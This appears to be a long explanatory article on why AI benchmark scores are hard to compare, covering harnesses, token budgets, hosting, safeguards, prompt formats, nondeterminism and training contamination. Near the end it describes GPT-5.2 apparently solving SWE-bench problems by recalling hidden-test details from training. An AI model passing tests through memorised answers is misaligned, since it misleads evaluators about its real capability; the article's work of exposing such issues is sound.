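# Which details of training and deployment must be specified for AI evaluation results to be comparable

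## What is being tested when an AI model is evaluated?

An AI evaluation runs a model on a set of tasks and reports how well it did, usually as a single number beside the model's name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, lists a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes beneath the results table that Astra ran in the company's own harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the benchmark's standard harness.

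TNW, a technology news site, had printed the two scores without that caveat. The harness accounts for some of the 92-point gap, but readers of the table can't tell how much. Each score is for a configuration, which consists of a particular saved version of the model, the harness, the budget, the way a provider runs the model and the safeguards around it. Developers use such scores to announce progress and governments draw on them to judge risk, so it matters which parts of the configuration two scores share.

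### From the task file to the score

The easiest way to see how many choices lie behind a score is to follow one question through an evaluation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmark results, has described this process for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice science questions.

An evaluation starts with a task file, which for a multiple-choice benchmark holds the question, the options and the correct letter. For GPQA-Diamond these are the same everywhere, but on other benchmarks the set of problems can vary. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure problems. The evaluator then puts the question into a prompt template. Epoch AI looked at four popular software libraries and found four different templates. One includes an instruction to think step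 by step, another also requires a last line in a fixed format, and a third requests only the letter. The libraries also differ in their system message (standing instructions that precede the question) and in their default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The default is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

The prompt template matters little for this benchmark. Epoch AI's average scores for the open model gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and scores from repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

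A harness needs little more than a template to pose a multiple-choice question, but it has far more to do when the task is to repair a program. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The harness assembles a prompt from the task description, the system prompt, the list of tools and the record of earlier steps. It then reads the model's output, carries out any tool call, handles errors, condenses the record as it grows, and eventually stops. The harness's developers choose how each step works, and their choices can determine the outcome of a run. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several harnesses. One of them, PI, set no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never returned. Another, OpenHands, stops a run after repeated identical failures, and it cut off 55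 runs.

The tools run inside an execution environment, typically a container that isolates the task from the rest of the computer. The container's memory limit is another setting that can affect results. Anthropic's engineers found that when the memory reserved for a container equals the limit at which the system kills it, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

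The harness sends the prompt through a programming interface, or API, and there may be more than one available. The developer MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, which tests a model in conversation with a simulated user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common format that most providers accept. Many evaluators also send their requests through an aggregator, a service that forwards them to whichever company hosts the model, and settings can be lost along the way. Epoch AI found that one host of gpt-oss never received the requested reasoning effort (how long the model should work on a problem before it answers), so all three levels gave the same performance.

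The host decides the maximum length of an answer, the software that runs the model and the numerical precision it uses. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and some hosts allow fewer. When Epoch AI compared hosts, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, so an overloaded server lowered the model's score.

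Safeguards may block a question before any answer comes back. Claude Fable 5 did not answer API requests that Anthropic's filters flagged as dangerous. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators had to count a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, turned this fallback on for the successor, Fable 5.1, and about 4% of the output tokens behind its published score came from other models.

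The last step is scoring. For GPQA-Diamond, the scorer is a short pattern-matching program that looks for the letter, and an evaluator has to adjust it to catch correct answers in odd formats. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests. Other benchmarks use a second language model to grade the answer, and Epoch AI reports that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect. The evaluator also decides how many runs to average and which results to print. For example, the scores in OpenAI's table for Astra are the maximum at any reasoning effort. According to Epoch AI, many of these choices matter little in isolation, but their effects can add up over the whole evaluation.

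### What a model name leaves out

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sorts the details an evaluator should specify into two groups. Identity conditions define the model by its architecture, version and any fine-tuning. The operational context covers the test conditions, such as access method, settings, tools, budget and hardware. A product name gives only some of the identity conditions and almost none of the operational context.

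Names and models also don't match one to one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers. In its table for Astra, OpenAI listed Mythos scores under the name Fable on two benchmarks and disclosed this in a footnote. One name can also cover several setups. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* has five entries for Fable 5.1, labeled by reasoning effort and fallback.

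| Layer | What it is | What a bare name can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Models released under one name | "Kimi K2" covers a Thinking and an Instruct model, which Epoch AI tested separately |
| Size | The number of weights | "gpt-oss" alone leaves open whether the model is the one with about 120 billion |
| Checkpoint | One saved version of the weights | Anthropic saves snapshots throughout training and reports on the final ones unless it specifies otherwise |
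| Post-training | The developer's training after the first large-scale training on text | During training there is also a "helpful-only" Claude without safeguards |
| Later fine-tuning | Further training of a finished model on chosen examples | A customer's altered copy may keep the original name |
| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the task | On one coding benchmark OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions on writing clean code |
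| Harness | Software that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic | Astra and Sol ran in different ones on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Reasoning setting | How much work the model puts in before it answers | A headline score may be the best of several settings |
| Budget | The tokens, turns, attempts, time or money allowed | Sol scored 5.5% on a cyber benchmark with a 300-turn limit, and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |
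| Serving configuration | Numerical precision, context limit and request handling | Some hosts cut answers short |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters, monitors and blocks | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only here |

Even a careful developer can describe part of a system unclearly. Anthropic says in one part of the system card that Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards, and in another that it has none. OpenAI says that Sol in ordinary ChatGPT chat differs slightly from Sol in the API, but doesn't explain how.

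Some evaluators want to test the whole product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses "system" for the complete application, meaning the model plus the document search, filters, tools and memory that a company has built around it. The company learns more from such a test about what its users will encounter. The government institute concedes that the results depend heavily on context and are difficult to compare across deployments.

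### Three treatments of a detail, three kinds of claim

An evaluator can hold any of these layers fixed by giving every model the same setting, optimise it by searching for the setting in which each model does best, or disclose it by reporting whatever setting they used.

Keeping a detail the same across evaluations is harder than it sounds. Li and colleagues requested high reasoning effort in every harness, but they caution that the same label may not mean the same amount of thinking. Epoch AI warns that an evaluator who instead optimises the harness for each model may end up tuning it to the test. Evaluators can disclose their choices under either approach, and Zhang and colleagues ask for disclosure rather than one harness everywhere. However, disclosure does not make the test conditions equal, and readers may not see it. OpenAI disclosed the change of harness for Astra in a footnote,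 but the two percentages spread without it.

Which treatment suits a detail depends on the claim that the test has to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three:

- A capability claim is about what a model can do at its best, after the evaluator has drawn out its strongest credible performance.
- A controlled comparison is about which of two models does better under equal conditions.
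- A safeguard claim is about how well a system's protections hold against a given kind of misuse or attack.

One benchmark can serve more than one purpose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses its standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface. It uses the other to see how well a model performs with the features that the model's developer designed for it.

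### When model and harness interact

This example uses invented numbers. S(model, harness) is the score when all other layers are held equal.

| Invented scores | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 |
| Model B | 65 | 70 |
| A minus B | −5 | +10 |

Model A's developer publishes a score of 80 from harness 2, and model B's developer publishes a score of 65 from harness 1. The published scores differ by 15 points, but A leads by 10 when both models use harness 2 and trails by 5 when both use harness 1.

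A reader who had all four scores might try to split the published gap into a part due to the model and a part due to the harness. There are two ways to do it:

S(A, 2) − S(B, 1) = [S(A, 2) − S(B, 2)] + [S(B, 2) − S(B, 1)] = 10 + 5

S(A, 2) − S(B, 1) = [S(A, 1) − S(B, 1)] + [S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)] = −5 + 20

In both lines, the first bracket compares the models within one harness and the second compares the harnesses for one model. The first line attributes 10 points to the model and the second attributes minus 5, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. The two would agree if harness 2 added the same number of points to every model, and a reader who knew that number could subtract it. Here it adds 20 points to A and 5 to B. Statisticians call this an interaction, and where there is one, no single "model effect" can be recovered from the published 80 and 65. Those two scores alone don't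 show which model would score higher in a shared harness. Averaged over these two harnesses, A leads by 2.5 points, but adding a third harness could change that.

Zhang and colleagues make the same point in terms of variance. When several models are each tested in several harnesses, the variance in scores can be divided into parts due to the models, the harnesses and the interaction between them. A ranking reflects the models themselves only if the interaction part is small compared with the models' part. An evaluator who uses a single harness gets a clear ranking for that harness. Varying both the models and the harnesses shows how far the ranking holds across harnesses.

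Li and colleagues varied both the model and the harness, and found a real reversal like the one in the invented table. On 63 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each task counted once, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands might vanish on a repeat, but its nineteen-task deficit in PI is much harder to attribute to chance. Claude also trailed GPT in the other two harnesses that ran both models.

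Two other papers offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o tied the stronger of two Claude models in one harness and scored below both in another, but the comparison used only 15 tasks, so a single task changes a score by almost seven percentage points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the harness can reverse a ranking within a benchmark.

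*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the scaffold's effect on results varies by benchmark, and that on some benchmarks changing only the scaffold can change which models appear to do best. It recommends that anyone evaluating the underlying model test it in several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions change. Someone evaluating a deployed product can instead treat the scaffold as part of what is being measured.

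## How much can a score change while the model stays the same?

Some of the largest measured changes come from ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game benchmark on which the press compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI and ARC Prize have each tested one model on it in two harnesses, and they describe the harnesses in enough detail to show why the results differ.

### What a model remembers between moves

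ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a two-dimensional game without instructions. The model receives the board as text, chooses an action, receives the new board, and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players, so a model that forgets what its earlier moves revealed loses points when it has to learn it again. A game can take hundreds of moves and many requests to the model, and at each request the model has only the information that the harness passes to it.

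Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, which then examined the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the working text it writes before answering. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which contained the early moves and observations.

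OpenAI built its own version of the harness, which kept the reasoning from one request to the next. It also used compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary, instead of dropping old messages. On the benchmark's public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's, where it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from each. It estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The official 7.8% score can't be compared with these because it comes from a separate set of semi-private games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

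ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. By September it was reporting two conditions. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort:

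| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

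The two headline scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, are the best from each and differ by 37 points. At equal reasoning effort, the difference ranges from 36 to 80 points. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and about 3 in the adapter. Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, a model should produce little private reasoning for the harness to keep, so much of the gain there may come from how the adapter handles the conversation history. ARC Prize didn't test the effects of keeping private reasoning and handling the history differently on their own.

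The adapter, which produced the higher scores, also used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. All twelve of these runs cost more than the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy, so a reader who took the budget from the policy would have the wrong figure.

Under the same policy, ARC Prize uses a single run instead of averaging several. Chance could therefore explain some oddities in the table, such as the Standard harness result being better at no effort than at low effort, but it can't plausibly explain a gap of at least 36 points in the same direction at all six effort levels.

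These results let us split the press comparison in one of the two ways set out earlier. Of the 92.1-point gap between Astra and Sol, 54.9 points are the difference between the two models in the Standard harness, and 37.2 are the difference between Astra's scores in the two harnesses. TNW noted in its correction that the jump from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still enormous. The other split requires a score for Sol in the adapter on the semi-private games. The closest figure is OpenAI's 38.3%, but it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize says differ in difficulty from the semi-private ones.

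A vendor post, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, compares that score for Claude Opus 5 with an official 30.16%, but the two scores almost certainly cover different games. The post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, and outsiders can't access the semi-private games. The vendor's harness also gave Opus 5 a command line, where it wrote 734 scripts, while ARC Prize provides no code tools by default. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the official test used only the High effort setting. The harness may well have helped a great deal, but the 70-point gap doesn't measure its effect.

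A harness can also be so specialised that it doesn't help on a different task. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Harnesses for coding and office work

Evidence from other agent benchmarks covers many more models, and the effects range from almost nothing to almost 50 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real bugs in Python projects, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI writes these figures with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, since The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart of three harnesses with scores from roughly 55% to 72%.

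Others have recorded wider gaps. Zhang and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where one model's score on a small version of SWE-bench Verified differed by nearly 48 points between harnesses. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 in Epoch AI's harness, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% in the Agentless harness. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools their harness provided, and each time failed a task they might have been able to solve. This may explain part of the gap. Different organisations ran the two DeepSeek tests, however, so the harness may not have been the only difference.

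*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a better-controlled study of five models in three harnesses, on assistant tasks that call for browsing and other tools. Its largest harness effect within one model was 28 points, according to *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on a harness for small models. The study's regression shows that the effect depends on the model. One harness had a coefficient of +1.29 for the baseline model, where a positive coefficient means more tasks solved. For Claude Haiku, an interaction term of −2.13 lowers the coefficient to −0.84, so the harness that helped the baseline model hurt Haiku. On a second slice of the data, the coefficient for the same harness was only 0.08, so the size of the effect is less certain than the 28-point maximum suggests.

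Several recent comparisons found much smaller effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on coding tasks. Each harness scored highest with two of the models, the seventh model was a tie, and no two harnesses differed in their average score across models. On the larger task set, eight of twelve differences between harnesses running the same model were no more than 5 points. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a leaderboard for questions about codebases, lists GPT-5.4 at 40.8 in OpenAI's Codex and 36.3 in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30 in mini-SWE-agent.

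*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) expresses the effect as a share of variance. Across 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. These shares look tiny because most of the variation is between easy tasks and hard ones. The variance of a solved-or-failed outcome can't exceed 0.25, so 0.3% of it corresponds to a standard deviation between harnesses of at most

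√(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The same calculation for the model's share gives at most 8.2 points. A harness effect of this size could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. The effect is also an average over models, so it can hide cases where a harness helps one model and hurts another.

Harnesses with similar scores can differ widely in how many tokens and how much time they use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, found that the choice among three harnesses affected quality modestly and running time substantially. Under a tight limit on tokens or time, the less efficient harness will therefore also score lower.

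Model strength may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Epoch AI says that harnesses matter most for weaker models. In the leaderboard scores gathered by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5, which the survey groups together, range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested the idea on ten models in seven harnesses. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses under a looser pass mark (a correlation of −0.73), but the relationship disappeared when only full credit counted (+0.16).

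How much the harness affects model rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, where 1 is perfect agreement. It estimates agreement at 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where models reproduce published research, and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, where they operate websites. The second estimate has an interval from almost 0 to 0.58, so agreement there is poor, but its exact level is uncertain. Low agreement on one benchmark is not a reason to distrust rankings on all the others.

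Li and colleagues found that models often performed better in another harness than in their own vendor's. For four of the models they tested, the best harness depended on the collection of tasks.

### How much the model may spend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks with limits of 10 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI summarises the result as an improvement of "up to 59%", without saying whether this is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. It is probably relative. On its main simulated network, The Last Ones, AISI reports the average number of steps completed out of 32. Going from 10 steps to 16 would be a relative increase of 60%, but only 19 percentage points. A gain of 59 percentage points would mean about 19 more steps.

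The comparison uses few runs. For several models, AISI made about 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 up to 100 million. Performance was still rising at the larger limit, so a score taken there is a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens and doesn't establish an upper limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, describes the shape of the curve. Success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If B is the number of tokens allowed, then

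success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

where b is the gain from each doubling. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens is 3.3 doublings. Two models with different values of b will be further apart at some budgets than at others, and their order can even change. AISI and Irregular found that newer models gained more from extra tokens, so a low limit tends to understate their lead over older ones. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since no success rate goes above 100%.

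About 8% of AISI's tasks in that study were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. The extra budget was useful partly because the harness had a compaction tool to keep track of the longer history. AISI says it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's, but comparing models in the same type of harness suggests that the ability to use a long budget varies by model.

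A later AISI study covered seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Success on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens (The Decoder again doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or relative change). No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have a completion rate of zero at a limit of 10 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model levelled off within the standard budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it wrote.

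The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For the best models, it was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over successive models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

### The company that hosts the model

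Anyone can host a model whose weights are public, and its score can vary by host. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. GLM-4.6's scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder's reading of the chart. That range is as wide as the smaller gaps between Astra's two harnesses.

Much of the range comes from failed or incomplete replies. Overloaded hosts refused requests, some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some had a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong only because it was testing the providers. In its regular benchmarking, it resolves nearly all such errors before publishing a score. The range therefore reflects the reliability of the service as well as the quality of the answers, and evaluators can remove a good part of it by checking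 the error log. Established models such as Qwen3 were less affected than newly released ones, so the problem is greater for evaluators who test a model in its first week.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores spanned 4.8 points on a composite of benchmarks and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Some of this spread would appear even if all the services were identical. When 19 scores differ only by chance, the best and worst are typically about 3.7 standard deviations apart, so random error with a standard deviation of 2.6 points would be enough to produce the whole 9.5-point range.

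Hosts can also slightly alter a model's calculations through quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some providers may serve quantized versions without disclosing it, so the operators of the French government's model-comparison site can't always tell when this has happened. Quantization doesn't always lower a score, and using more bits doesn't guarantee the same result. *HindsightBench* (2026) ran the weights of Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of precision, with an 8-bit version as the reference. The 4-bit version matched the reference on all three measures under test, while the 16-bit version didn't match on one. Earlier work cited in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) showed that an average can also stay the same while many individual answers change.

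Scores can also depend on the software that runs the weights. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites a study by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which scores varied by up to 16.6 points across five such programs. An evaluator who uses an API usually can't see which program the host uses.

### Prompt wording and answer format

Epoch AI found a smaller range than these for gpt-oss, which scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond across prompts and temperatures. Six points is about 12 questions, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Prompts may still affect scores, but any effect was too small to detect in this test of one reasoning model on one benchmark.

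Smaller open models can be much more sensitive. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models on 3,679 questions in 26 configurations, which varied details such as how answer options are labelled. Four models came first in at least one configuration. Gemma4-31b won 16 configurations by a median of about 180 questions, and qwen3-14b won 8 by a median of about 100. These margins are too large for the wins to be near-ties decided by luck. When two models were compared, the difference came from questions where at least one model's answer changed between configurations, and the models tied on the rest.

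A correct answer can also get no credit if it is in the wrong format. Epoch AI recorded a score of 15% on GPQA-Diamond for Yi-34B-Chat, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. The scoring program accepts answers only in a fixed format, and Yi-34B-Chat often didn't use it. Such a score depends on both knowledge of science and the ability to follow a formatting instruction.

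### Why repeated runs differ at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove chance from a model's answers. The model scores every possible next token, and at this setting the software always picks the one with the highest score. But the scores are not always computed in the same way, so the highest-scoring token can change.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the cause to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A computer that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which it adds. If two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference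 can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, run in batches of identical copies. In a batch of 8, the answer diverged from the original at token 58, while in batches of 32 and 128 it matched the original. A test of one prompt shows that such changes can happen, but not how often.

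The effect on scores can be large for small reasoning models, which write long answers and so have many chances to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero in 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy of one 7-billion-weight model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9% in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but close to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format, can change the text even on identical hardware. They also tested a partial remedy that recalculates at higher precision when candidate tokens are almost equally likely, but its benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above.

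Agents add more variation because one different command early in a run can change the steps that follow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

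### What repetition can and can't fix

Running a test again reduces this kind of random error but leaves differences in configuration where they were. In symbols, the result of one run is

result = S(c) + e

where S(c) is the model's long-run average score in configuration c, and e is a random error that averages zero. If e has a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. It settles on S(c), the score for that particular configuration.

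If a model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, just below what Bjarnason and colleagues found, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a 3-point lead is weak evidence. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces this to about 0.7 points, and a 3-point lead becomes convincing. But if the two sides used different harnesses, more runs only give a more precise measurement of the combined effect of model and harness. They wouldn't shrink Kimi K2 Thinking's 15-point spread across harnesses.

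In small studies, random error can look like a configuration effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, or four of the 15 tasks. In a repeat of one Claude Sonnet test with nothing changed, the score rose from 73% to 87%, or two tasks, which is half the size of the supposed harness effect.

Whether a detail counts as random error can depend on the evaluator's access. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can fix the batch size, so its effect is part of the configuration. Someone who uses an API shares the server with unknown customers, so the same effect looks random. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error from minute-to-minute fluctuations, but it doesn't correct for a host that cuts off every answer at the same length.

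Repetition also assumes that the system under test doesn't change. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated attacks. A later checkpoint with the same name completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI disclosed the change. Readers can miss such a change when an evaluator gives the model's name but not the checkpoint. The example doesn't show how much a setting can affect a score, because the weights also changed. An API can also hide other changes. *compar:IA* notes that it can't verify whether a proprietary service returns the model's own answer or adds routing, processing or tools.

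Benchmarks and published tables can also change while keeping the same name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and notes that its harness had a major upgrade in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable. TNW reports that after Astra launched, OpenAI changed the FrontierMath score in its table for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry noise of a few points, depending on checkpoint, harness and run. "Noise" here includes both random error and differences in configuration.

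### When undisclosed settings matter little

Differences in settings do not always have large effects on scores. On GPQA-Diamond, developers' own scores usually match those measured by outsiders. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. For Grok 4, the published score was 87.5%, and Epoch AI measured 87%. The largest differences were 2.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.7 points in the other direction for Mistral Large, whose published score came from a third party. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

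The test could detect only gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more, because Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged about one point higher. Chance or favourable settings could explain this difference, but it is too small to change most conclusions about these models.

There is at least one exception on the same benchmark. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify them, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

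Matching scores are easy to get on GPQA-Diamond because each question takes one request and the model needs no tools or memory of earlier steps. Undisclosed settings probably matter little on tests like this when the model reliably follows the answer format, the host doesn't cut its answers short, and more tokens no longer raise the score. They can also matter little on long tasks if strong models run in general-purpose coding harnesses with an ample budget. Even then, a third of the differences on the larger task set in *What Does a Harness Buy?* exceeded 5 points.

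Whether an undisclosed setting matters also depends on the size of the difference a reader cares about. A setting that moves scores by 3 points can't overturn a 20-point lead. But the reader needs evidence beyond the two published scores that 3 points is the right figure for that benchmark and those models. An evaluator can provide it by rerunning part of the test with a second harness, host or budget.

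## Do evaluators need to know how a model was trained?

An evaluator can rerun a test with another harness, host or budget, but they can't rerun the training that produced the weights. For most recent models, they can't see the training data either. Two models can get the same score even if one works out the answers to unfamiliar questions and the other has practised on similar questions or already seen the answers.

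Psychologists who test animals face the same difficulty. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes simulated tasks for testing animal-like skills in AI, explains that researchers interpret an animal's success in light of its evolutionary history, previous training and familiarity with the apparatus. They try to rule out that the animal solved the task with an ability other than the one being tested.

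*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination, where the training data includes the test items, from overtraining on the kind of task in the test. Training can also make a model's performance depend on a particular prompt or harness, and the checkpoint a developer tests may not be the one it releases.

### Test questions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified takes its bug-repair problems from public code repositories, which many developers also use as training data. A model's fix counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI put the Verified set together in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gives two reasons for stopping. Some tests reject correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems and fixes in training. Only the second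 problem has to do with how a model was trained.

OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for extra features that the description left out. These 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Fixing this fault requires repairing the tests, and better information about training wouldn't help.

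OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the problem statement doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentions this parameter and roughly which later software version introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, but OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one, so we can't tell how many of those points came from memory.

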